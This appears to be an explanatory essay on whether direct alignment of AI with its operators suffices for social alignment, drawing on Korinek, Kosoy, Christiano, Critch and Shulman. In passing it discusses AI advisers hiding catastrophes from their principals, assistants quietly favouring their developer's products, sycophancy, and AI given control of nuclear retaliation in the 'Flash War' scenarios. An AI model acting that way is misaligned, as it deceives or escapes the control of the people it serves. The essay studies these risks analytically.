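# Social alignment of transformative AI: whether AI can represent diverse human interests in firms, governments and markets

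## Alignment with one party and alignment with society

AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to do what someone wants. In most technical work, that someone is a single person or organisation, such as the user or the company that runs the system. Social alignment is the wider problem of making the combined effect of AI systems fit the interests of everyone they affect. An AI that does exactly what its owner wants may harm people the owner does not care about, and many such AIs together may produce a result that none of their owners wanted. Researchers disagree about how much of the wider problem would remain if the narrower one were solved. Much of the disagreement concerns firms, governments and markets, because societies already use them to try to get people to act for the benefit of others.

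### Transformative AI

The question matters most for AI powerful enough to change how those institutions work. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016), written for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, defines "transformative AI" as AI that sets off a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. One example would be a set of systems that could do the jobs held by most of the world's full-time workers in 2016, without human help and at roughly the cost of human labour. The definition also covers narrower systems, such as an AI that could develop a decisive new technology without human scientists, even if it were useless at most other work.

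In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Muehlhauser reported that most readers underestimated the scale of change the term refers to, because it resembles common talk of a "fourth industrial revolution". The intended comparison is with the first industrial revolution, after which six measures of human empowerment and wellbeing changed far more than they did around the Black Death or the two world wars.

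Some economists now define transformative AI more strictly. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) reserves the term for AI that lets unaided machines do every economically valuable task better than people, and notes that no such transformation has happened yet. In *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek describe asking economists at a September 2025 conference to assume something close to this: millions of systems at least as capable as the most brilliant humans, each working 10 to 100 times faster. For questions about institutions, the looser definition is probably more useful, because a company could hand most of its decisions to AI, and a state most of its administration, well before machines beat people at everything.

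### Principals, agents and externalities

In economics, a principal is a person or organisation that delegates a task, and an agent is whoever takes it on. When a homeowner hires a broker to sell a house, the homeowner is the principal and the broker is the agent. Korinek and Balwit (2022) point out in *Aligned with Whom?* that the broker needs some freedom to be useful, but that this freedom also lets a broker with other aims do damage. The usual remedy with human agents is rewards and penalties. With AI, developers can also try to shape the agent's goals directly.

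The same party can be both an agent and a principal. A company's board is an agent of the shareholders and a principal to any AI system it uses. An AI that serves the board faithfully will serve the board's aims even where they differ from the shareholders'.

An externality is an effect of a decision on people who had no part in it and whose interests the decision-maker did not consider. *What Are Externalities?* (Helbling, 2010) uses the standard example of a polluter that weighs the costs and profits of production but not the harm to people living near the smokestack. Because the polluter does not bear that harm, it produces too much. Externalities can also be good. A company's research adds to knowledge that others use, and since the company does not earn the whole return, it does too little research.

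An outcome is Pareto efficient when no change could make anyone better off without making someone else worse off. If one traveller has tea and wants coffee, and another has coffee and wants tea, the situation is not Pareto efficient until they swap.

Suppose a night shift earns a factory owner $100 and costs the neighbours $150 in illness and lost sleep. If the neighbours paid the owner $120 to cancel the shift, the owner would be $20 better off and the neighbours $30 better off, so running the shift is not Pareto efficient as long as such a deal is possible. The economist Arthur Pigou proposed in 1920 that governments tax polluters by the amount of the harm, and a $150 tax would stop the shift. Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that the parties could sometimes settle the matter by bargaining. According to Helbling, this requires clear property rights, low negotiation costs, and no important facts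 that are uncertain or known to only one side.

Pareto efficiency is a weak standard because it ignores how resources are distributed. A world in which one person owns everything can be Pareto efficient, since giving anything to the others would make that person worse off.

### Direct and social alignment

Korinek and Balwit use these ideas to distinguish two senses of alignment. An AI system is directly aligned when it pursues goals consistent with those of its operator, regardless of the externalities it imposes on others. It is socially aligned when its goals are consistent with the broader goals of society, including the welfare of everyone it affects.

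They illustrate the difference with two invented cases. A developer called Ted wants a résumé-screening program that is free of racial bias, so he leaves applicants' race out of the training data. But the data reflect past bias and still include names, addresses and schools, which correlate with race. The program learns to rely on these correlates and produces biased hiring decisions. Ted did not get what he wanted, so direct alignment failed. The second developer, Mark, builds a recommender for a social network to keep its users as engaged as possible, and it works. He then learns that it is sharply increasing political polarisation, and leaves it running. In this case direct alignment succeeded but social alignment failed.

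Korinek and Balwit also give a variant in which the polarisation dismays Mark. The program and the harm are the same, but this case counts as a failure of direct alignment because Mark chose a goal narrower than what he cared about. An engineer would need to know what Mark wanted to tell the two cases apart. Better alignment techniques would help Mark in this variant, as they would have helped Ted and his applicants. They would not prevent the harm if Mark were indifferent to it, and might even give him a recommender that polarises people more efficiently.

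Delegation to an AI has three steps in this account, and it can go wrong at each of them:

1. The principal identifies the goal, that is, works out which goals would lead to the outcomes they want. The dismayed Mark went wrong here.
2. The principal conveys the goal to the system. Korinek and Balwit's example is Tim, who tells his phone at 11 p.m. to "call Jon" and wakes his boss, because the contact list has his brother as "Jonathan".
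3. The system turns the goal into action. Ted's program failed at this step: the aim of unbiased hiring was sound, but the training data led to biased choices.

In social alignment, the first step is to work out what a whole group of people wants, rather than what a single principal wants. The other two steps change little from direct alignment. Research that makes AI systems better at following instructions therefore helps whoever gives the instructions, but it does not determine who should give them.

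In the ideal case, society would have a complete ranking of all the available choices, which economists often write as a social welfare function, and would operate the AI itself. Social alignment would then be direct alignment with society as the operator. Korinek and Balwit treat this case only as a benchmark, since people disagree too much for a complete ranking to exist, and they propose a weaker test. Suppose nearly everyone prefers A to B and A to C, but people are split between B and C. A socially aligned system never picks B or C when it could pick A, but the test doesn't determine how it should choose between B and C.

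An AI that harms some people may still pass this test. For example, it might displace some jobs but create so much value that society would accept the exchange. The result also depends on which group the test is applied to. If a company's AI serves the company's workers, shareholders and suppliers, Korinek and Balwit count it as socially aligned at the level of the company, even if it takes customers from a rival. It may also pass at the national level, because most countries permit competition that benefits consumers. Social alignment protects more people in a larger group, but it is harder to reach because larger groups agree on less. Korinek and Balwit can point to only a few basic worldwide agreements, such as the wish to avoid human extinction.

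The word "operator" also blurs the difference between an AI's developer and its users, most of whom did not build it. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini et al., 2024) describes alignment as a relation among four parties: the AI agent, its user, its developer and society. On this account, a system is misaligned if it disproportionately favours one of these at the expense of another. A developer that profits from attention might build an assistant that keeps its users dependent on it, or an assistant might help its user dominate other people. A system can also favour society too much, for example by restricting its users too heavily for the sake of national security, so an AI that always put collective goals first would also be misaligned.

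Existing law already provides some social alignment. Rules that bind an operator also apply to the operator's AI. For example, a civilian who may not kill may not program a robot to kill either. Korinek and Balwit argue that this default can break down if operators ignore the rules or if a new capability makes the rules out of date. Their example of such a capability is surveillance. When watching a person took many hours of human labour, governments watched only their most important targets, so a legal limit on mass surveillance would have been redundant. AI has removed the need for most of that labour.

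### AI aligned with no one, with a few, or with everyone

The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy drew a similar distinction in 2020, in a reply to a survey of research areas by the computer scientist Andrew Critch. Kosoy distinguished progress in what AI can do, progress in "atomic" alignment, and progress in social alignment. Atomic alignment is the ability to align a single system with a single user, which is close to Korinek and Balwit's direct alignment. Kosoy defined social alignment for all AI systems together rather than for one system at a time. The relative speeds of the three kinds of progress lead to three different outcomes.

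In outcome A, atomic alignment falls behind capability. Transformative AI is aligned with no one, and the future contains almost nothing that people value. In outcome B, atomic alignment keeps up but social alignment does not. AI serves a small part of the population, which gains absolute power and abuses it to create an extremely unequal world, perhaps after wars between factions. In outcome C, both kinds of alignment keep up, and AI serves humanity as a whole. Kosoy ranked C best and A worst, but acknowledged that some versions of B could be worse than A and expected reality to look more like a spectrum.

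Kosoy wrote that, besides the ranking, the choice of what to work on depends on how fast each kind of alignment would advance by default, how hard each is, whether progress on one has to wait for the other, and how bad outcome B would be for people outside the elite. Kosoy was less convinced than Critch that social alignment should be the main focus. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, asked why firms and governments could not simply use aligned AI to represent their shareholders and constituents.

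Outcome B could well be Pareto efficient. If a small elite holds everything, any gain for the rest may have to come out of the elite's share, so the objection to such a world is about distribution rather than efficiency. The opposite failure could occur if every person had a loyal AI of similar strength. Competing on their owners' behalf, those AIs might leave everyone worse off than if they had cooperated. Kosoy classifies outcomes by whom AI serves, so this one has no obvious place in the classification.

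### One human or many, one system or many

Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, classify cases of delegation by the number of human stakeholders and the number of AI systems, always listing the number of humans first. This classification covers alignment with society as well as alignment with one party.

| Type of delegation | Illustration |
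| --- | --- |
| Single/single | One person asks one assistant to plan a trip |
| Single/multi | One company runs a fleet of delivery robots |
| Multi/single | The residents of a city share one system that manages traffic |
| Multi/multi | Rival investors send their own trading programs into the same market |

Critch and Krueger wrote that most technical research on catastrophic risks from AI had concentrated on single/single delegation. Critch's survey puts preference learning, the study of how a system can learn what a person wants, under single/single. It puts computational social choice, the study of algorithms for collective decisions, under multi/single. Critch said that about half of the motivation for writing the survey was the worry that single/single progress is not enough to prevent an existential catastrophe.

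An institution can count as a "single" human stakeholder if it is united and organised enough for an AI system to model it as one person. Critch and Krueger leave it as an open research question when that condition holds. A company whose managers give its AI clear instructions can therefore belong in the single/single row even if the shareholders disagree with the managers and with one another.

Critch and Krueger also doubt that single/single situations would last. Once one party can delegate effectively to one powerful system, outsiders will want a share of the control, and the creators may disagree about how to use it. The creators can make money by selling copies, and other research groups will try to build the same thing.

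Repeating an AI operation many times is enough to make safety harder. Critch considers an operation that happens a million times and asks how safe each instance must be to give even a 55% chance that none ends in disaster. If *p* is the chance that one instance goes safely, and failures are independent, then *p* to the power of a million must equal 0.55, so *p* is about 0.9999994, or one failure in roughly 1.7 million. Real failures would not be independent, because AI systems share designs and react to one another, so the calculation is only a guide to the order of magnitude.

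Interactions between systems can also cause harm even if none of them malfunctions. Critch and Krueger's example is the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, a sudden collapse in American share prices, which they attribute to trading algorithms run by competing parties. If they are right, the market could have crashed even though every program did what its owner intended. They contrast the crash with the Montreal Protocol of 1987, in which governments used ordinary diplomacy to deal with a global externality. They agreed to ban the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, 14 years after scientists discovered the damage. One crash and one treaty are weak evidence about transformative AI in either direction, but the treaty does show that people can bring a harmful technology under control without a technical fix.

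That kind of diplomacy depends on institutions that speak for large numbers of people. A board gives instructions in the name of its shareholders, and a ministry does so in the name of citizens. An AI that follows those instructions is directly aligned, even if they don't reflect the interests of the shareholders or citizens. Direct alignment could therefore succeed while things still go wrong for the people whom firms, governments and markets exist to serve.

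## The argument that direct alignment would be enough

Christiano, in asking about firms and governments, challenged the idea that social alignment is a separate technical problem. Shareholders and citizens already depend on organisations to act for them, and those organisations depend on human staff who may have aims of their own. If a company replaced some of its staff with AI that reliably did what the company wanted, it might well represent its shareholders better. People who expect AI to make representation harder need to explain how.

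### Christiano's questions

Christiano was replying to Kosoy's description of outcome B, in which AI serves a small part of the population and that group takes absolute power. He could think of several ways in which this might involve a failure of social alignment, and he had questions about each:

- Firms and governments might be unable to use AI to represent their shareholders and constituents. Christiano asked what method of aligning AI with a single user could work for a person but not for a firm or government.
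- AI might advance unevenly, so that one group gains far more power or profit than the rest. He asked why that group would then choose to use techniques for social alignment, even if researchers had developed them.
- AI might complicate governance so much that organisations could no longer represent anyone. Here he asked for a mechanism, and whether social alignment would help by making new kinds of organisation possible.
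- The world might already be gravely unequal, because governments represent people badly and most people own little capital, and AI might make this worse. He asked how social alignment would prevent that.

Kosoy answered that AI serving everyone would most naturally come from a "direct democracy" system, which collects and combines input from the whole population. Systems built for single users could imitate this only with difficulty. If there were only a few, anyone who hijacked the channel people use to instruct them would gain enormous power. If each person had one, the systems might cost too much, and people without special training would have to be able to use them correctly.

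Kosoy thought a lot depended on how an AI system's power grows with the money and time spent on it. If only an enormous investment could produce a powerful system, there might be just one, and it would need either a democratic design or very robust control over who could use it. If personal AIs were cheap and together had as much power as those of companies and governments, nobody would need a system aligned with many users at once, though the personal AIs would still have to cooperate. Between these extremes, there would be many powerful systems but far fewer than people. Kosoy expected a free market to lead to outcome B in that case, because companies and governments would use their capital to gain power through AI until the rest of the population became irrelevant.

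Christiano thought a direct-democracy AI was a fairly unlikely route to a good outcome. Even if AI was aligned with a state and under its control, he doubted that a procedure inside the AI would replace the state, and thought it probably shouldn't. On this view, parliaments and boards would go on combining people's wishes as they do now, and AI would carry out the result.

### The argument in four premises

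Christiano asked questions and did not set out a complete argument. But his comments, together with those of Kosoy and the researcher Carl Shulman, who writes about the economics and politics of advanced AI, suggest one with four premises:

1. A method that aligns AI with a person also works for an organisation.
2. Organisations answer to people who want to keep control of them.
3. Aligned AI warns its principals of dangers and helps them reach agreements.
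4. Protecting human interests costs too little to make anyone lose a competition.

If all four are true, firms and governments can use AI to serve the people they answer to. Those people can learn from the AI when competition or conflict is heading for disaster, and they can agree to stop it. Those who keep the agreement don't fall so far behind that they have to abandon it. Direct alignment would then be enough to avoid the worst outcomes without a separate technical solution to social alignment.

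The outcome would not necessarily be fair. In a company that gives each share one vote, the owner of a thousand shares would still have a thousand times the say of the owner of one. People with no shares in a company and no vote in the country that regulates it would have no say at all.

A weaker conclusion, which is easier to support, is that AI would not make representation worse. This might be true even if boards often neglect small shareholders, governments often neglect poor citizens, and AI changes neither. AI would have to help shareholders and citizens monitor firms and governments at least as much as it helps managers and officials avoid scrutiny. Christiano made a similar comparison in 2021. He wrote that competition already leads people who trade with one another to produce and save a lot, and that he did not see why this would change if aligned AI took their place. People whom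 institutions already fail would be no better off, but the weaker conclusion would be enough to rebut the claim that AI creates a new problem of representation.

Some of the premises are conceptual and others are empirical. The premise about organisations as users is mainly conceptual, because it depends on what "aligned with an organisation" means. How much control shareholders and citizens really have and how many resources it takes to protect human interests are empirical questions. Christiano thought that protecting those interests would take extremely few resources, whereas Critch feared that competition would favour those who stopped protecting them, as in his story of automated companies called the Production Web. The premise about warnings is partly conceptual, because an AI that knew of a coming disaster and hid it from its principal would not count as aligned. Whether an aligned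 AI would also have foresight and skill at brokering agreements is an empirical question.

### Aligning AI with an organisation

A company can instruct an AI system through the same people who instruct its staff. If the system is aligned with the company whenever it does what those people want, then the claim that alignment methods work for organisations is almost true by definition, but alignment in this sense guarantees very little. Suppose a pension fund and a local family own a company. The fund wants higher dividends, and the family wants to keep the factory in town. The same alignment method will produce an AI that obeys the board, whichever owner the board favours.

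If alignment with the company means serving all its shareholders, the claim is stronger and much less obvious, because someone has to turn the owners' conflicting wishes into an instruction. Christiano would presumably answer that companies already have procedures for this and that AI need not replace them. His argument then depends mostly on the claim that organisations answer to people who want to keep control. Those people may want control without having it, and a 2025 dispute about gradual disempowerment was largely about who controls organisations.

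The argument also depends on governments working well, even where firms do. In the earlier example of the factory whose night shift harms its neighbours, an AI aligned with the owner has no reason to stop the shift. The neighbours depend on their government to protect them, which it can do by taxing or forbidding the shift. If the smoke drifts across a border, the people it harms may be neither shareholders in the firm nor constituents of the government that regulates it. Their own government would have to negotiate for them, so the argument relies on AI being good at helping principals reach agreements.

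### Warnings from honest advisers

Christiano suggested in 2020 that aligned AI could help people negotiate and draft agreements. Another commenter on Critch's survey imagined an agent that helps two people write a contract within limits set by a third. Developers could build such an agent only once they knew how to make AI do what a person wants, so on this view direct alignment makes some kinds of social alignment possible.

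Shulman made the most detailed case for relying on warnings, in a 2021 discussion of Critch's essay *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. He pointed out that a few governments hold a large share of the world's power. By his figures, the United States, its NATO allies and Japan together produced more than $40 trillion a year and China more than $14 trillion, out of a world total of more than $130 trillion. AI and computing were even more concentrated. These governments already regulate companies, and have sometimes invaded small countries, when far less was at stake than the survival of humanity. They have also avoided nuclear war with each other despite decades of rivalry.

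Suppose alignment works well enough that a government's AI will not blatantly lie to it about a coming catastrophe. Superintelligent advisers would then tell the leaders of the major powers that conflict or unregulated AI could kill everyone, including the leaders. The advisers could also help each government stop an AI company or its products from overthrowing it. The major powers would be few enough for bargaining to be feasible, and strong enough to make large sacrifices and still stay ahead of smaller rivals. Shulman added that this could change if AI let tiny firms or countries match the superpowers, in AI or in weapons of mass destruction, before the major powers could stop them.

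Climate change is a counterexample to the argument that direct alignment would be enough. *My response to the alignment / AI representatives proposals*, a forum essay, compares the advice of an honest AI to the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Scientists agree that the consequences of climate change will be dire, yet governments have not done enough together to prevent them. Political systems can be slow or captured by short-term interests, and they may be unable to pass unpopular measures even when the long-term danger is clear.

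Shulman had anticipated the comparison, and expected leaders facing their own imminent death to behave more as they have towards nuclear war than towards the climate. That seems reasonable for a sudden catastrophe, but less convincing for a slow loss of representation, which might never threaten the leaders' lives and would mostly harm people who have no part in the decisions. So his argument better supports the claim that aligned AI would prevent extinction than the claim that it would keep institutions responsive to ordinary people.

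In a 2024 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Shulman argued that trustworthy AI advisers could change how countries are governed. At present there is no agreed way to tell when a decision-maker has acted irresponsibly. If experience showed that following AI advice was wise, ignoring it might come to look less like an understandable mistake and more like falsifying a company's accounts. He used the COVID-19 pandemic to illustrate how much harm credible advice could have prevented. The argument answers part of the climate objection, because leaders who would be blamed for ignoring advice have a personal reason to listen. But it works best for decisions that come up often enough for advisers to build a record, and a warning of human extinction would have no close precedent.

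Evidence on how well AI can forecast is still hard to interpret. *Ben Stewart's quick takes* noted that projections from two forecasting benchmarks, ForecastBench and FutureEval, both had language models matching superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of prediction, by June 2027. Stewart then learned that the best models on ForecastBench could see the forecasts of a human crowd, which might account for much of their performance. If so, the projection is weaker evidence that an AI adviser could warn of something most people do not yet expect.

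### Letting AI design the cooperation

Kosoy made a different case for starting with direct alignment. As Kosoy understood Critch, any method of alignment makes a system somewhat less capable, and competition pushes each operator to give up some alignment to keep pace. AI systems designed to cooperate could make deals that removed this pressure. Designing cooperative AI would therefore be a research problem of its own, alongside aligning AI with its user.

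Kosoy saw merit in this but suggested that people could hand the problem to the first aligned systems, even if those systems were not yet good at cooperating. They would have reason to make themselves cooperative if they saw even a small chance that others would do the same, because cooperative systems can make deals that benefit both sides. Shulman likewise thought that aligned AI could do the technical work on cooperation once it was smart enough.

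The incentive Kosoy describes depends on whether a cooperative system can protect itself from one that only pretends to cooperate. If it can't, changing first might be a serious mistake. An AI that can solve coordination problems may also arrive too late to help with the more important ones, which Shulman thought would arise earlier, between people who were still developing the technology. Kosoy called for more research and concluded only that direct alignment could plausibly take care of cooperation.

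### Critch's demand for systems that fit into society

Critch's 2020 survey warned that successful alignment could make society harder to understand, because people would use aligned AI to do far more and the world economy might become too complicated for humanity to follow or hold to account. Christiano replied that AI could represent people here too, by helping them understand society and influence how it works. This looked to him like another single/single problem.

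In response, Critch compared giving everyone a loyal AI to turning up the volume on each person's agency. He argued that this would not automatically make society healthier and might bring a destructive outcome sooner. For example, more capable assistants may give two groups already in conflict better ways to fight.

Critch wanted developers to align AI with the rest of society as well as with its users. He meant that a system should fit into society, which depends on both its design and its goals. It should be transparent, and other people should be able to see that it is beneficial and fair. Otherwise, he expected people to fight over what the system was doing and whether it was fair, and he thought the resulting instability and competition would make a catastrophe more likely.

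Suppose two towns share a river, and the upstream town runs an AI system that controls the dam. The system may release an amount of water that both towns would accept as fair. But if the downstream town cannot check this, it will not be able to tell a dry summer from theft, and it may build its own dam or sabotage the existing one. A public record of the water levels and the rule for releasing water might help, but making the AI more loyal to the upstream town would not.

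The obvious reply is that a well-aligned AI would see this and make itself easier to check, because a feud is bad for its users. Critch accepted that this might happen, but he still preferred to build systems that fit into society from the start. He thought doing so was necessary to bring existential risk (the risk of human extinction or something comparably bad) below about 3% or 1%. He attributed the largest share of this risk to problems other than AI being misaligned with its users or creators.

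Critch's point adds a condition to the claim that aligned AI can help people reach agreements. The parties have to be able to trust one another's systems, and an AI can be perfectly loyal to its principal without giving anyone else a reason to trust it. Neither Critch nor Christiano offered much evidence on the empirical question of whether aligned systems would develop ways to prove their good faith in time.

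### An accidental war between mostly aligned systems

Critch's 2021 essay includes a story called "Flash War", in which two countries each build AI to monitor the other's weapons and deter an attack. In one version, the systems retaliate automatically by annihilating the enemy and its allies. In the other, human officers watch the systems' output and have public orders to annihilate the enemy if they perceive an attack. One country's system malfunctions, and everyone dies.

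Critch accepted that this could count as an accident and that more reliable detection would make it less likely. But the result also depended on the countries' practice of deterring threats with threats. He connected this to "structural risk", a term the researchers Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe use for dangers that come from how the parties relate to one another. Here the danger came from deep distrust and the lack of any way to de-escalate.

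Because it begins with a malfunction, the story does not show that systems working as intended could cause a war. Another participant in the discussion gave Shulman a version without the malfunction, in which no leader knowingly takes an enormous risk:

1. Leaders on both sides hand most military decisions to AI, in the mistaken belief that it is extremely competent at making them.
2. The AI systems are mostly aligned but not that competent. They commit to retaliating on a hair trigger, tell their leaders so, and persuade them in good faith that this is the best strategy and will not end in catastrophe.
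3. Something triggers the commitments. The war moves too fast for the leaders to intervene, or they decide that their best chance is to leave the AI in charge.
4. The systems bargain badly and remain unsure of the other side's resolve, so they fight until humanity is extinct or has collapsed beyond recovery.

Shulman found it implausible that leaders would need or choose to delegate so completely and irreversibly to such incompetent systems. He expected any AI powerful enough to control nuclear weapons to be reasonably good at forecasting the risk. Bargaining might still fail and lead to mutual destruction, but the AI should have given its leaders an accurate estimate of that danger beforehand.

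The story's author was less sure, because leaders who had seen AI outperform people in many other fields might assume that it would do so in war, and competition might push them to deploy it before testing it properly. Leaders have trusted overconfident military bureaucracies before. If they did judge their systems correctly, it might be only because researchers had already developed good ways to test how AI behaves in conflicts, and direct alignment was supposed to make that kind of work unnecessary. Even if leaders could take back control, they might not want to during a war that the AI seemed better able to fight.

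Fast technological progress could make the uncertainty in the final step worse. *AI takeoff and nuclear war*, another forum essay, argues that such progress would probably give states more secrets about their own technology, and more valuable ones. A state might believe it had a decisive advantage but be unable to use it on a small scale without giving its adversary a chance to learn and respond. According to the essay, however, such secrets are probably only rarely a major cause of war.

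The story is best read as an objection to relying on warnings. Its AI systems are honest but wrong, and their leaders believe them. Better alignment, meaning more loyalty or honesty, would not have saved anyone, but more competent forecasting might have. Shulman's reply therefore rests on an empirical claim about what powerful AI will be good at.

### Alignment judged by results

Kosoy and Christiano objected that the AI in Critch's stories seemed misaligned in the ordinary sense of not serving the goals of its own users or owners, so better direct alignment should have prevented the harm. Critch asked whether they were pointing to a particular bad decision or just inferring misalignment from the bad ending. Christiano still thought the stories strongly suggested misalignment, but agreed that they described too few decisions to be sure.

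Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*, warns against inferring misalignment from results. Suppose an AI system in 2000 had invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models. People at the time could reasonably have called this aligned. If transformers later contributed to severe harm, judging the invention by its consequences would mean calling the same act misaligned in retrospect. Großmann proposes judging a system against a target fixed in advance, much as negligence law judges people by what they could have known when they acted. Without such a target, the claim that aligned AI does not cause disasters would be true by definition.

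Part of the dispute came from Critch treating alignment as a matter of degree. A system could be aligned well enough for its users to keep running it and still fall short of what they wanted. Christiano agreed that alignment comes in degrees, but he called it a central example of misalignment when a system keeps its owner happy from one decision to the next while drifting from what the owner really wants. Direct alignment that met Christiano's standard would prevent more of the harm in Critch's stories, but it would be harder to achieve.

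Großmann also argues that alignment does not carry over from individual systems to groups. He cites a 2026 experiment by Shen and colleagues, who compared single agents with organisations of several agents. All the agents were built from models trained to follow Claude's constitution, the document in which the company Anthropic sets out how its AI should behave. The organisations were better at achieving business goals but did worse on ethical criteria. As Großmann acknowledges, none of the experiments he cites established that the agents were perfectly aligned to begin with. The experiments are evidence that current safety training does not guarantee good group behaviour, but they do not establish how more capable and better-aligned systems would behave.

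In the 2021 discussion, Critch gave a probability of at least 10% that two or more cultures would gradually give up control over their technology this century, until humanity went extinct without having chosen to. He gave at most about 3% to a single power taking over the world. He said both figures had fallen over the previous three years or so because computer scientists were discussing the dangers more openly and governments were pressing for regulation. Shulman gave no number. He thought that even with aligned advisers on both sides, the United States and China might well wreck the world by knowingly taking enormous risks, but probably wouldn't. He also thought reasonably effective direct alignment would remove a large majority of the risk.

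Someone could accept Critch's 10% and still agree with Shulman that most of the danger would disappear if AI told the truth to the people it works for. Critch's figure covered every way such a race might happen, including those in which AI deceives these people.

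## What it means for an AI to represent a person

It helps to ask what it would take to represent one person before asking whether an AI could represent all of a company's shareholders or a country's citizens. The political theorist Hanna Pitkin gave the best-known account of representation in *The Concept of Representation* (1967). In the word's root sense, to represent people is to make them present where they are in fact absent. Theorists disagree about what this requires, and four of the ideas Pitkin examined matter most for AI.

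Consider an invented case. Rosa rents a flat in a town that lets residents vote through personal AI agents. Her agent has interviewed her at length and can read her messages. Whether it represents her could depend on any of the following:

- Authorisation: Rosa gave the agent the right to vote for her.
- Accountability: Rosa can find out how the agent voted, demand an explanation and replace it.
- Resemblance: the agent has Rosa's opinions, or at least gives the answers she would give.
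- Acting in her interest: the agent votes for what is good for Rosa.

An agent can meet one of these conditions and fail the rest. A company could train an AI on Rosa's posts without telling her, and the AI might answer every question as she would, but it would have no right to vote on her behalf. A good lawyer may represent a client while sharing none of the client's opinions. Pitkin put most weight on acting in people's interests while staying responsive to their wishes. On this view, a representative may use judgment, but one who keeps going against people's wishes owes them a good explanation.

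Accountability is hard to carry over to AI. Politicians listen to voters partly because they want to keep their seats, but an AI agent may not care whether Rosa replaces it. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) argues that incentives, monitoring and enforcement may all work poorly on systems that make uninterpretable decisions at great speed and scale. The company that sells Rosa the agent does respond to incentives, but they may be the wrong ones. *AI loyalty* (Aguirre, Dempsey and colleagues, 2020) points out that doctors and lawyers owe their clients a duty of loyalty, while AI assistants have no such duty and can quietly favour products that make money for their developer. The paper proposes that developers design assistants to avoid conflicts of interest and disclose any that remain. For example, if the developer of Rosa's agent owned land in her town, she would want to know that before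 the agent voted on a land tax.

### Delegates and trustees

A representative can act as a delegate, who votes as the people represented would vote, or as a trustee, who votes for what the trustee judges best for them. Edmund Burke made the classic case for trustees in 1774, when he told the electors of Bristol that "your representative owes you, not his industry only, but his judgment". In *From Delegates to Trustees*, Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025) apply the distinction to AI. They note that most research treats AI as a delegate, because it scores models by how well they reproduce the opinions people express. They also connect the distinction to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to tell users what they want to hear. A sycophantic model matches its users' beliefs at the expense of their interest in accurate information.

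*One Person, One Bot* (2025) proposes something between a delegate and a trustee, an AI that people "employ" much as they would hire a lawyer. The AI would work for the person's interests and preferences but contribute its own expertise, including the ability to read large amounts of technical material. This is probably close to what most people would want. But a lawyer who is unsure what a client wants can ask. The choice between delegate and trustee matters most when the agent has to act and the client has said nothing on the subject.

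### A vote on something new

Suppose Rosa's town is voting on whether to replace its property tax with a tax on the value of land alone. Rosa has never thought about this. Her AI agent could go by her stated preferences, her informed preferences or her interests.

Rosa's stated preferences are what she has said she wants. She once told the agent that she was against new taxes, which suggests a no vote, though she didn't have this tax in mind. Her informed preferences are what she would want if she learned the facts and had time to think. After a weekend of reading, she might decide it is unfair for landowners to profit whenever the town builds a park nearby, and support the tax. Her interests are what would be good for her, whether or not she wants it. She will soon inherit her mother's small house on a large plot, and the tax would cost her a lot, so her financial interest favours a no vote.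 She may also have an interest in living in a town where her friends can afford to stay, and someone has to decide how much weight to give that.

Rosa's old remark and her financial interest lead to the same vote, so she could not tell from the vote alone which one the agent had followed.

Rosa may also have no preference for the agent to discover. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values rather than already having a complete set. If so, Rosa's view of the tax could depend on which article she read first or which neighbour she talked to. An agent that predicts she would say yes has picked one of several ways her thinking could have gone. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would align a general assistant with the standards of a good assistant instead of with its user's preferences. A good assistant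 would presumably tell Rosa that she hasn't made up her mind yet, and ask her what she thinks. If there was no time, it could abstain, but then she would have no say while everyone else's agent voted.

Fulay and colleagues tested what happens when an AI acts as a trustee. They had GPT-4o write biographies of 100 fictional Americans, then asked four language models to vote for these people on contested policies, such as higher immigration, and on five subjects where experts largely agree. As a delegate, a model simply predicted the person's vote. As a trustee, it gave a yes vote and a no vote a score from 0 to 100 for how well each would serve the person in each of the next six five-year periods. One version of the experiment then added up the scores using the formula

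U = u₀ + αu₁ + α²u₂ + α³u₃ + α⁴u₄ + α⁵u₅

where u₀ is the score for the first period and α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much the future counts. The trustee chose the vote with the higher total.

The value of α can change which vote scores higher. Suppose a yes vote scores 40 in the first period and 60 in each later one, while a no vote scores 50 throughout. With α at 0.9, yes wins by 261 to 234. With α at 0.4, no wins by 83 to 80. A developer who chose α without asking Rosa would in effect be deciding her vote.

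When the trustees put more weight on the long term, their votes moved towards the expert consensus. Support for restricting carbon emissions rose from 75% to nearly 100%. But on contested policies, the votes moved towards the models' default opinions, which they gave when no voter was specified. Support for more immigration rose from 59% to 92%. Agreement with the default opinions on contested policies rose from 19% to nearly 62% among Republican profiles and fell from 92% to 86% among Democratic profiles. Profiles with incomes under $50,000 shifted much more than those with incomes over $100,000.

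Since the voters were fictional, nobody can check whether the delegates predicted them correctly or the trustees served them well. But the experiment suggests that switching everyone from delegates to trustees would most change the votes cast on behalf of conservative and poorer people.

In *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, Atkinson and Saproza (2026) had Google's Gemini 3 Flash recommend a party to each of 6,022 Germans who had voted in the 2025 federal election. They gave the model each voter's positions on immigration, climate policy, and taxes and social services, along with how important each issue was to the voter. To judge the advice, they multiplied the distance between the voter and a party on each issue by the issue's importance and added up the results. The party with the lowest total was the best match. For example, if a voter is at 9 on the 11-point immigration scale and gives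 the issue the top importance of 5, immigration adds 10 points to the total for a party at 7.

Gemini recommended a party that matched just over half the voters better than the one they had chosen. It recommended a worse match for about 12% and the same party for most of the rest. The gain was 43% larger for people with the least interest in politics, who were also the least likely to know the parties' positions, than for those with the most interest.

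People choose parties for many reasons that three policy questions can't capture, as Atkinson and Saproza acknowledge, so we can't conclude that half of these Germans voted wrongly. Someone who agrees with a party on all three questions may still vote for another because they think its leaders are incompetent. An agent that voted according to this person's stated policy preferences would overrule their deliberate choice.

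### Predicting a person's answers

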